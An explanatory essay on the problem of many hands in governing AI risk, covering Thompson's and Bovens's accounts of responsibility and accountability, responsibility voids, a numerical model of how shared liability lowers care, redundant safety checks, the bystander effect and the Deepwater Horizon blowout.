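# The problem of many hands in governing AI risk

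## Many hands, accountability and the parties that share control of AI

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many parties contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article about government officials, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, later tied it to a theory of accountability. Writers on computing took it up in the 1990s because few computer systems have a single maker. After an accident involving AI, people who want an explanation or compensation may not know whom to ask. The problem can also make accidents more likely, since a company that controls one part of a system may take less care than it would if it expected to answer for the whole.

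Suppose a hospital uses a program to sort photographs of moles into harmless ones and ones a doctor should look at. One company trained a general image model on photographs from the internet. A second company adapted the model to skin and sold the result to the hospital. The program runs on a cloud company's computers. A standards body wrote the test the program had to pass, and a regulator accepted the test result. Then the program puts a patient's melanoma in the harmless pile. The training photographs showed few people with dark skin, the second company never checked for that, the test did not require the check, and the hospital had stopped asking nurses to look through the harmless pile. If any one of these things had been different, a doctor might have seen the melanoma in time, so each organisation can truthfully say that others contributed to the failure.

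### Thompson's argument

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that the two usual answers to this difficulty distort the idea of responsibility. He thought moral philosophers had missed the difficulty altogether. In a later version of the argument, *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) wrote that they tended to picture the official as someone who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone.

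Under the hierarchical answer, the person at the top is responsible for everything that happens below. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson objected that real politics does not follow clear chains of authority. He argued that superiors have imperfect control over the people who act for them, and that it is wrong to blame superiors for everything those people do. He was also suspicious of how readily leaders accept "full responsibility". Thompson (2014) returned to this point in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, arguing that a political leader who takes the blame typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other contributors often stops there.

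The collective answer spreads responsibility over everyone in the organisation, or assigns it to the organisation and to nobody in particular. Thompson (2017) argued in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation is responsible, then either all its members are equally to blame or none of them is, whatever each one did. Ordinary moral judgement makes finer distinctions. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a book in which Thompson developed the argument, picked out some of them: people who fought a policy are less responsible than people who pushed it, and people with more knowledge or more power to act are more responsible than people with less. A verdict that "the hospital failed" would treat a nurse who protested against the end of the second check the same as the manager who ended it. Thompson did not object to fining organisations,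 but he objected to stopping there, because individual members bear the consequences of the fine and individual officials have to carry out the reforms.

He himself proposed personal responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they meet two criteria. The causal criterion is that their act or omission is a cause of the outcome, and the volitional criterion is that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

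A person meets the causal criterion if the outcome would not have happened but for what the person did or failed to do. The criterion is "deliberately weak", in the words that Dobel quotes, and many people in the melanoma case meet it. Meeting it only makes someone a contributor. Judging whether a contributor was an important cause also requires considering what we could expect of that person, so an executive whose neglect had a small effect may still deserve special mention if preventing the harm was her duty. It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly, because we can probably identify who was behind "the failure to try the program on dark skin" but not who is behind "the harm that AI does to patients".

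Officials often try to escape the causal criterion by saying that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. In a large organisation this is frequently true, because people in the same post are interchangeable. But Thompson showed that if this excuse cleared one person, it would also clear each possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore amended the criterion, drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act is a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. For example, if either of two managers can approve a product for sale and both do, neither approval is necessary, because the other is enough, but both managers are causes under the amended test.

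Wikisum includes two refinements from the original article. First, the excuse may carry weight when the official adds that the replacement would have done worse. An AI company makes this claim when it trains dangerous models because less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field, and the claim depends on whether the company does take more care. Second, Thompson accepted "it's not my job" as an excuse from officials whose jobs were far removed from the chain of events. He did not automatically accept it from advisers who recommended a course that someone else chose, because their responsibility depends on how much influence they had. Standards bodies are in much the same position as those advisers.

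Under the volitional criterion, the standard excuses are "I didn't know" and "I had no choice". Thompson accepted ignorance as an excuse only where it was neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, a superior is negligent if she should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, for instance because the organisation rewarded speed, even if she did not foresee a particular subordinate's blunder. Officials who say they had "no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. Thompson compared them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does with the options he has, and a fair judge has to determine which alternatives were realistically open to him.

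On this account, causation only sets a threshold for responsibility, while ignorance and compulsion come in degrees and so make people more or less responsible. Thompson also cautioned that ranking officials by fault does not determine what share of the compensation each should pay. Officials also remain responsible for what they did in earlier posts. In an example Dobel reports, Abe Beame could not fairly be blamed for the measures he was forced to take as mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis. But he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and he bore much of the blame for the accounting practices that helped cause the crisis.

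Individual responsibility can account for much of the harm, but not always all of it. Thompson conceded that even if every contributor to a disaster is blamed in proportion to their fault, the harm may exceed the sum of the faults. This led him to the idea of "design responsibility", the duty to oversee and repair the way responsibilities are divided.

### Answering to a forum

In Thompson's sense, a person is responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and have no good excuse. Bovens's work addresses a separate question, whether anyone can make that person answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, Bovens (2006) complained that "accountability" had become a word nobody could be against, and defined it narrowly with seven elements. There is (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor has an obligation (3) to explain and justify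 (4) its conduct; (5) the forum can pose questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior.

Under this definition, a company that publishes a report on the safety of its AI model is transparent, which may help a forum later, but it is not accountable if nobody can question it about the report or do anything about the answers. Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, so consulting the public beforehand does not count. The consequences need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only investigate and publish, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

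A forum that faces many hands has to decide whom to call. Bovens distinguished four strategies.

Under corporate accountability, the forum holds the organisation itself to account. Courts and regulators like this approach because they do not have to work out which employee did what. However, it is open to Thompson's complaint about collective responsibility. It also often excludes criminal prosecution of public bodies, since most European states gave their own organs immunity when Bovens wrote.

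Under hierarchical accountability, the minister, chief executive or commander answers to the outside world and then calls subordinates to account in turn. Most public organisations officially work this way. One objection to using it for punishment is that the penalty bears little relation to what the person at the top did, and people lower down can avoid blame by letting her take it.

Collective accountability lets the forum pick any member of an organisation and hold that person to account for the conduct of the whole organisation. Bovens thought this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. In a fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would hold the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who tolerated them and a statistician who merely processed data equally accountable. He thought the strategy suitable only in special circumstances, such as a small board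 whose members decide everything together.

That leaves individual accountability, in which each person answers for their own contribution, as when a medical tribunal examines one doctor's conduct. Bovens considered it the most morally adequate. But it requires the forum to establish who did what, which corporate accountability avoids. Even if the forum does this perfectly, the gap Thompson described between the sum of the faults and the size of the harm will remain.

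The converse difficulty is the problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to many forums that each apply their own standards. Bovens counted at least five kinds around a public body: political forums such as parliaments, voters and the press; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and interest groups or clients. They want different information and may reach opposite verdicts. An auditor might praise the hospital for saving money by dropping the nurses' second check, while a disciplinary tribunal might condemn a doctor for agreeing to drop it. Having many forums also doesn't solve the problem of many hands. If the auditor looks only at the hospital and the product regulator only at the program, two competent forums can each be satisfied without asking how the program and hospital work together.

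### When nobody seems to be responsible

An outsider who asks who is responsible may get no answer for several reasons, which people who write about many hands often conflate. In a responsibility void, nobody meets the two criteria because every contributor has a valid excuse. In other cases, somebody meets them, but the forum cannot find out who because the records are missing, secret or too technical to read. In still others, everyone can see who contributed, but each share is so small that no contributor thinks it worth acting. Thompson had this last situation in mind when he warned that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it.

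These problems need different remedies. Better records and stronger powers to demand them will identify a hidden contributor. They won't fix a responsibility void, because even an investigator with perfect information would find that everyone involved had a good excuse. A void calls for dividing the tasks differently. Where each party's share is small, the remedy is to change each party's incentives by changing what it stands to lose.

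Philosophers disagree about whether true voids exist. The case for them comes mainly from Philip Pettit, who spoke of a "problem of no hands". It rests on a puzzle about committees called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a committee of three will appoint a candidate who is good at research, good at teaching and a good colleague. It votes on each quality separately, and the majority votes decide the outcome.

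| | Research | Teaching | Colleague | Member's own view of the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | against |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | against |
| Member C | no | yes | yes | against |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | the committee appoints |

The candidate gets the job even though all three committee members oppose the appointment and vote honestly. Pettit concluded that no member is responsible for the appointment, though the committee as a body may be.

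Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called conclusions of this kind too quick. Under the test they set out in later work, a person is responsible for an outcome if she was capable of acting as a moral agent, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative with a smaller chance of contributing. Member A had such an alternative, because she could have voted "no" on all three qualities and so done her best to block an appointment that she thought wrong. On this view she is responsible for the appointment, and so are B and C.

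The main disagreement is over whether misreporting one's opinion counts as a reasonable alternative. Pettit assumed that it does not, while Braham and van Hees think that it often does, and that the void appears only because a moral rule forbids strategic voting. The question also arises in practice. An engineer who must certify one component, and who believes that the component is sound but the product is dangerous, is in A's position. It seems wrong to ask her to falsify the certificate. But she can usually do something else, such as tell someone who has power over the whole product, and if she keeps quiet, Thompson's causal criterion covers that omission. Pettit's void therefore requires a fairly closed procedure, in which members can do nothing but vote. Duijf and Van De Putte went further and asked whether voids can arise even where members may vote untruthfully.

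The case against responsibility voids is weaker outside committees, as its own defenders admit. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees gave the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a strategy with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure. The harm in this example is trivial, but Braham and van Hees also pointed to sharecropping in India, where a similar coordination failure may help to keep people poor.

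The melanoma case could contain a related kind of void. Suppose the company that trained the image model had good reason to believe that any medical buyer would test it on all skin types, and the buyer had good reason to believe that the trainer had already done so. Both beliefs are reasonable but false, so both companies have the excuse of ignorance. Braham and van Hees thought the conditions for such voids were peculiar in a committee, whose members sit in one room. They seem much less peculiar between companies that know each other through a contract. Still, such a void is hard to sustain, because once the first accident has exposed the gap, any competent company should expect mistakes of that kind, and by Thompson's standard its ignorance is negligent from then on.

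Braham and van Hees also proved that any way of making decisions that rules out voids must either allow fragmentation or have a dictator, meaning one person who can force any possible outcome alone. Fragmentation occurs when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee ties between three candidates, and the chair's vote gives the job to Ben. Ben and Alice both work on the theory of social choice, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the fact that the department hired a social choice theorist, since she helped to produce the tie and could have voted for Charlie, but she is not responsible for the fact that it hired a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the fact that the department hired a man, but not for the fact that it hired a social choice theorist.

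So where several parties share control, at least one possible course of events will leave either a responsibility void or fragmented responsibility. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to a void, but admit that it is opaque to anyone seeking redress and invites disputes over whose feature of the outcome mattered more. Their theorem is idealised in that it counts any feature of an outcome as potentially important, and it shows that voids or fragmentation can occur, not how often they do. It also concerns moral responsibility, so a legislature can settle accountability without contradicting it by making one party answer for the whole outcome, whether or not that party is morally responsible for all of it.

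### Separate companies and separate states

Thompson and Bovens wrote mostly about officials inside organisations, and much of what they proposed depends on those officials having a common superior. A minister can order a department to hand over its files, move a task from one unit to another, and discipline the person who did it badly. An AI developer, a cloud company and a hospital in the same supply chain have no common superior. They rely on contracts instead of orders, and a contract gives each party only the rights it negotiated.

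Bovens's strategies work differently as a result. Corporate accountability was attractive because the forum could turn to one organisation without working out who did what inside it. With five organisations, the forum has to work out which of them did what. The hierarchical strategy starts with whoever is in charge, and nobody is in charge of all five unless a law or a contract creates that position. Individual accountability requires an investigator to follow a decision through several firms, each with its own lawyers and trade secrets.

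The excuses change too. A plea of ignorance becomes more plausible, because a hospital may have no right to see the photographs another company used to train a model. But a buyer can also arrange its own ignorance by signing a contract that gives it no right to inspect, and a strict judge might call that negligent. "Someone else would have done it" now refers to competitors and is often true, since a cloud company that turns a customer away may lose the business to a rival. Thompson's reply still applies, because every rival could offer the same excuse.

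Courts and regulators have firm power only over parties within their own state's reach, so they may be able to question an AI system's deployer but have no way to compel a developer in another country to answer. Governments are also among the many hands, since they may fund a technology, buy it, or decide not to regulate it, and there is seldom a forum above them that can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

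### Many hands in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating software "bugs" as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of use. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her argument in the context of machine learning.

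Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels, all of which can operate at once. First, no single person in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may themselves be unreliable. Fourth, when software controls a machine, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a fault lay in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

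Machine learning adds more parties to the list. Cooper and colleagues traced the stages of developing and using a model, which engineers call the pipeline. Someone turns a vague aim into a task that a computer can learn, and chooses the data. Others pick a type of model, often one that another institution designed. Developers train many versions, often repeating earlier steps, and keep the one that scores best on a measure they have chosen. If the model goes into use, another group monitors it. A bias can enter with the choice of data and grow when developers select among versions, so no single stage contains the whole mistake.

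Reusing models increases the number of people who contribute to a system. Large companies release general-purpose models, such as Google's language model BERT, that are already the work of many people, and smaller firms adapt them to particular jobs. If a model then causes harm in a use that its maker never had in mind, the blame may lie with the firm that chose it for that use, or partly with the maker for failing to state what the model was fit for. Cooper and colleagues were writing about models that a firm could download and examine. When a developer keeps its model on a host's computers and sells access, the buyer can examine far less.

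The other barriers to accountability make the problem of many hands harder to overcome. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time in tests. When it misses a cancer, its developers can say that they always expected some errors, and it is hard to prove otherwise for any single patient. If accuracy later falls, they can call the decline a bug when the real cause was carelessness, or patients unlike those in the tests. Describing the program as intelligent makes it even easier to treat it as the culprit, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

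Cooper and colleagues were nonetheless fairly hopeful about tracing a harm back through reused components, which they regarded as a technical challenge that engineers can address. On that view, many AI cases would be ones where somebody is responsible but outsiders cannot yet see who. Tracing does seem able to establish what each party did, but it is less help in deciding what each party ought to have done. A complete log of the melanoma program would show that neither company tested it on dark skin, but not which of them should have. Unless some law, contract or professional standard has already assigned the task, a forum has to decide that after the event.

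### Who can see, change and stop what

Six kinds of party come up repeatedly in cases about AI. The developer trains the model, the host runs the computers, the deployer puts the system to use, and the user works with it. A standards body writes technical rules that others may adopt, and a regulator applies the law. What each can do varies with contracts and national law, but the typical position is roughly as follows.

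| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and test results; day-to-day use, if it serves the model itself | The model, its built-in safeguards and the terms of use | A release or a customer's access, but not copies of a model that it has already published |
| Host | Who is paying, how much computing they use and unusual network traffic; usually little of the content | The security of the machines, limits on network access, the rental terms | Any job on its own machines, sometimes only by cutting off harmless work as well |
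| Deployer | The purpose, the setting, the complaints and many of the results | The system's instructions, the data and tools within its reach, the human checks around it | Its own service |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | How far to rely on an answer | Their own use |
| Standards body | Published research and whatever its members bring to it | The text of the standard | Nothing directly; a standard has force only through a law, a contract or a buyer's demand |
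| Regulator | Reports, complaints and whatever the law entitles it to demand | Binding rules, within its mandate | Sale or use in its territory, where the law gives it that power |

One company may have several of these roles. A firm that trains a model, runs it in its own data centres and sells an assistant built on it is developer, host and deployer, so an investigator can put nearly every question to that firm. Where the roles are separate, different parties tend to hold the knowledge and the power to act on it. The deployer is often among the first to learn of a harm but cannot retrain the model. The developer can, but may not hear of the harm unless the deployer passes the complaint on. The host can halt the system within minutes but is usually the party least able to tell from its own records that anything is wrong.

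## Why divided responsibility can lower care: a worked example

A hypothetical example with numbers shows how much less careful companies can become when each expects to bear only part of a loss, even if everyone knows who controls what.

Suppose five organisations work on one AI system: a developer, a company that adapts the model, a testing firm, a host and a deployer. Each can spend money to reduce the chance of an accident that would cost 100 (in millions of dollars, say). If they spend a total of x on care, the probability of the accident is 1/(1+x). With no spending the accident is certain, with spending of 1 the probability is a half, and with spending of 4 it is a fifth. The first few units of spending provide most of the reduction, and no amount brings the probability to zero.

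### One party and five

A single company that controls the whole system and pays for the whole accident will spend another unit on care as long as that unit reduces its expected loss (the probability times 100) by more than 1. Going from 3 units to 4 lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.20 and saves 5. Going from 8 to 9 saves about 1.1, but going from 9 to 10 saves only about 0.9, so the company stops at 9. The probability is then 0.10 and the expected loss is 10. Including the spending on care, the total expected cost is 19, which is the lowest possible.

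If the five organisations instead split the loss equally, each would pay 20. A fourth unit still saves the group 5, but the organisation that pays for it saves only 1, which is what the unit costs. A fifth unit would save the group 3.3 but the payer only 0.67, less than the unit costs, so nobody pays for it.

Let s be the amount a party would have to pay after an accident. Extra spending reduces that party's expected loss at a rate of s/(1+x)², and the party stops spending when the rate falls to 1, which happens at x = √s − 1. For the single company, s is 100, so x is 9. For each of the five organisations, s is 20, so x, their combined spending, is about 3.5. The probability of an accident rises to 0.22 and the total expected cost to about 26. Each organisation makes the same calculation as the single company but leaves out the 80 that the others would lose.

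| Parties sharing the loss equally | Total spending on care | Probability of accident | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.14 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 33.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100.0 |

Sharing the loss between two parties does little damage. With a hundred parties, nobody finds even the first unit worth buying.

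If the shares are unequal, so that one organisation would pay 60 and the other four 10 each, the first spends about 6.7 and the others spend nothing. The total cost is 19.7, close to the lowest possible. The economist Hal Varian proved in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost makes all the effort and the rest free-ride. A lead party can therefore bring care close to the best level without bearing the entire loss.

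It matters a good deal which party bears the whole loss. Suppose the developer gets twice as much care for its money as anyone else. If it bears the whole loss, it spends 6.6 and the total cost falls to 13.6. If the host bears the whole loss, the total is 19 again. With equal shares the total is 18.5, because the developer does some of the work cheaply. Placing the whole loss on the wrong party can therefore cost more overall than dividing it equally, although in this example it still makes the accident less likely (0.10 against 0.16). Varian accordingly recommended charging the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, but noted that this familiar rule of accident law is correct only in rather special circumstances.

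### Why a better split may not help

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied a group whose members divide their output when nobody can observe how hard each one works. He proved that no way of dividing the output will lead every member to put in the best level of effort. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains the proof. To keep a member from slacking, the rule for dividing output must reduce his pay by as much as he gains from slacking. At the best level of effort, his gain from slacking a little about equals the output the team loses. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by that amount. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by about five times the drop in output. But the members are dividing only the output, so their total pay falls by the same amount as output.

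The theorem covers teams in which the best result requires some effort from every member. It does not apply to the worked example, because one organisation's spending can replace another's, so a single party can do everything. In real systems, often no single party can. In the melanoma case, only the hospital could keep nurses looking through the harmless pile, and only the companies could test the program on dark skin before selling it. A law that charged the whole loss to the developer would give the hospital no reason to keep the nurses on, unless the developer could make it do so.

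Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider who does not have to balance the budget. If the state made each of the five organisations pay 100 after an accident, each would face the same choice as the single company, and total spending would return to 9. The victims would receive 100 and the state would keep 400. This result depends, however, on how the parties feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that such schemes do not generally produce the best effort from people who dislike gambling with large sums. Varian also warned that if the extra money went to the victims, some people might try to get injured.

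Timing can lower care further. A developer usually finishes most of its work before a deployer starts, and the deployer can see roughly what it has bought. Suppose only those two matter, and an accident would cost the developer 60 and the deployer 40. If both had to choose at once, the developer would spend 6.7 on care and the deployer nothing. If the developer goes first, it can spend nothing, because the deployer will then find it worthwhile to spend 5.3. This leaves the developer better off but raises the probability of an accident from 0.13 to 0.16. Varian showed that when efforts add up, a system is never more reliable if the parties act in sequence than if they act at once, and it is sometimes less reliable.

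Some risks depend on the least careful party rather than on the sum of everyone's efforts. A burglar needs only one unlocked door, so a building is only as secure as its most careless tenant makes it. In this "weakest link" case, free riding disappears, because a tenant who slacks off lowers his own protection too. Identical parties can reach the best level of care, but they can also get stuck at any lower level, since nobody gains from having a better lock than the neighbour's. Making one party pay for everything does not work here, because the others have no reason to match its efforts. Varian's solution was a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short of it pays. The case for a lead party is therefore weaker when an attacker can break in through the company with the poorest security than when any of several companies could have caught a fault.

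### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the parties can pay. A lead party with assets of only 20 can lose no more than 20, so it would spend 3.5, the same amount as the five spent together.

The example also assumes that each company knows its share in advance. A company may expect to escape liability because investigators will not trace the fault to it. If each of the five expects to pay 10 instead of 20, total spending on care drops to 2.2. Joint and several liability can raise a company's estimate, since it might have to pay the full sum.

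The least realistic assumption is that the organisations make no contracts with each other. All five would gain from an agreement to spend 1.8 each, because each one's expected cost, including its share of the loss, would fall from about 5.2 to 3.8. But any one of them could do better still by breaking the agreement, since its expected cost would be only 2.4 if it spent nothing while the other four kept to it. The contract therefore needs a way to check what each party has done, such as a right to inspect test records. Where inspection is cheap, contracts could remove most of the problem. A lead party could also pay whichever company takes care most cheaply, so naming the wrong lead party would matter less.

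### How decisive is one contribution?

A company that skipped a check will often argue that the check would probably have made no difference. Under Thompson's causal criterion, someone either was a cause or was not. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of degree in *Responsibility and Blame*. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change to make this one decisive.

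Suppose a committee of eleven elects a candidate 11–0. For one member's vote to be decisive, five others would have to switch, making the vote 6–5. So k is 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/(5+1), or 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, k would be 0 and each of the six members in the majority would have a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares and do not have to add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

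When several organisations check a product for safety, the measure gives each one less responsibility if they all catch a fault than if they all miss it. Suppose there are five organisations and any one of them can stop a dangerous release. If all five catch the fault, four would have had to miss it before the fifth was decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5 for the good outcome. If all five miss it, any one of them could have prevented the accident alone, so each has a degree of 1, or full responsibility.

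Before the event, though, a checker that believes each of the other four misses 10% of faults can expect its own check to matter for only 1 fault in 10,000. Chockler and Halpern call this expected degree of responsibility the "degree of blame". In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may prefer to calculate blame from what a person should have believed. A company that should have known the other checkers were cutting corners too would then be little excused by its belief that its own check would rarely matter.

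There is some evidence that people judge roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple test of whether each player made the difference or a score based on how far off each player's count was. The measure was never meant to settle moral questions, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to Thompson.

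### Five checks or one

There is a good argument for having several organisations check for faults, despite the problems described so far. If five independent checkers each miss 10% of faults, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Even a very careful organisation would struggle to match that alone.

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this kind of reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). American officials were adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that more guards might mean less security, partly because people, unlike spare parts, know about each other and may leave the work to each other. Suppose each of the five checkers relaxes because the other four are there, and misses 70% of faults. Together they miss 0.7⁵, or about 17%, more than the 10% one careful checker would miss.

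However, the five checkers must each become much less careful before they do worse together than the one careful checker. If each misses half the faults, together they miss about 3%, and they do worse than the careful checker only when each misses more than about 63%. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes a similar point about Sagan's figures. Sagan had supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that a force of six is useless. Bunn instead let each extra guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then became much stronger than it ever was in Sagan's version, and weakened only slowly as it grew. With a cut of 5%, it became almost perfect.

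Bunn also thought that having more guards can improve effort, since some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. He pointed out that there was no public data on the size of any of these effects, and suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that the plants already staged. A researcher could run a similar test for AI by planting known faults in a system and comparing how many a testing firm finds when it believes it is the only checker with how many it finds when it knows of four others.

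Shared blind spots seem more worrying than relaxed checkers. The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on the checks being independent. Suppose 2% of faults are a kind no checker looks for, perhaps because all five use the same test photographs. Then the five together miss at least 2% of faults, which is 2,000 times the original figure, and a sixth checker using the same photographs would miss them too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic lines for safety. All three ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires*, shared failures of this type made security fall as guards were added, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the shared failures worse. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's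 hypotheses, it shows which of them does most harm if they are true, but cannot confirm that they are.

### Evidence from bystanders

The best-known evidence that people do less when others could act comes from psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student then heard a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Some students believed they alone could hear it, and others believed one or four more people were listening.

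| Others believed to be listening | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one person in such a group would report in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the victim's chance of being helped, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one person in a group of n responds. Each person was less likely to respond in a larger group, which almost exactly cancelled the advantage of having more people. But help came later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having been helped, while a victim with five listeners had none. The students who did nothing were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in. The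 percentages are rough because only 13 students were tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes.

Later research confirmed the effect on individuals but found that it varies with the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount, and by less when the situation was dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, a slight man became violent towards a woman, and 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When the man was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

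Outside the laboratory, victims seem more likely to get help when more people are around. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this happening by about 10%. This is consistent with Darley and Latané, because each person may be less likely to help in a larger group even though the chance that at least one person helps is higher.

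Companies in a supply chain are more like the students in separate rooms than the people in the street, because they usually cannot watch each other's checks and a flaw in a model is much harder to notice than a fight. But a company has months to act, and it can give an employee the job of looking for flaws, which nobody had done for the students. The experiments make it plausible that a company would take less care when it knows that others are checking, but they are little help in estimating how much less.

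## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: three companies and a conflicted regulator

Accidents can show more than laboratory experiments about how companies behave when they share control, because investigators can read what the people involved wrote to each other. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed eleven workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement.

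### The decisions

Oil and gas deep below the seabed are under very high pressure. Three barriers could hold them back at Macondo: the cement at the bottom of the well, the column of heavy drilling fluid (called mud) inside the well, and the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the sea floor. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) traces how the companies weakened each barrier.

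BP's engineers chose to line the well with a single long steel tube, which was harder to cement than the alternative. The tube had to hang in the middle of the hole for cement to flow evenly around it, and BP had six devices, called centralizers, to keep it there. On 15 April a Halliburton engineer told BP that, based on his computer model, the well needed more, and a BP manager got permission to fly out another 15. A colleague then objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to fit, so BP used only the six it had. It didn't tell Halliburton, whose staff found out when one of them overheard a conversation on the rig.

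Halliburton also kept information from BP. Two laboratory tests in February indicated that its cement mix was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the results in an e-mail that did not mention the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at the result. The cement failed a third test in April. Laboratory staff then ran a fourth with a longer preparation time and got an arguably better result, but Halliburton may have pumped the cement before that result was ready. BP received the fourth result six days after the blowout.

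BP had technicians standing by to examine the finished cement with instruments, but sent them home because no fluid had leaked into the rock during pumping. The lack of leaks revealed little about whether the cement had sealed the well. The only remaining check was a pressure test. The crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that oil and gas were leaking in. It rose three times. According to BP's supervisors on the rig, a Transocean colleague attributed the rise to a harmless "bladder effect". The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero, and declared the well sound even though the first pipe still showed a high reading. The people interpreting the test knew little about the trouble with the cement because hardly anyone on shore had told them.

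The crew then began replacing the mud with much lighter seawater. BP's plan had them do this before they set a second cement plug, so the cement at the bottom was the only barrier inside the well while the blowout preventer stood open. For about 40 minutes the pressure data showed signs that oil and gas were coming in, but Transocean's crew missed or misread them. When they finally tried to close the blowout preventer, it failed to seal the well. Four months earlier, another Transocean crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident in the North Sea after a similar test. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but by its own account they never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

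The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk. Seven of these decisions saved time, and all nine had a safer alternative. BP made most of them, and Halliburton and Transocean made one each, perhaps with BP's involvement. The Commission could not say whether anyone knowingly chose a riskier option to save money, and it found no sign that anyone had formally assessed the combined dangers. People may have tolerated a doubtful step because they expected to catch any mistake at a later one. In an e-mail about the centralizers, a BP engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that they would probably get a good cement job. If they did not, they could repair it.

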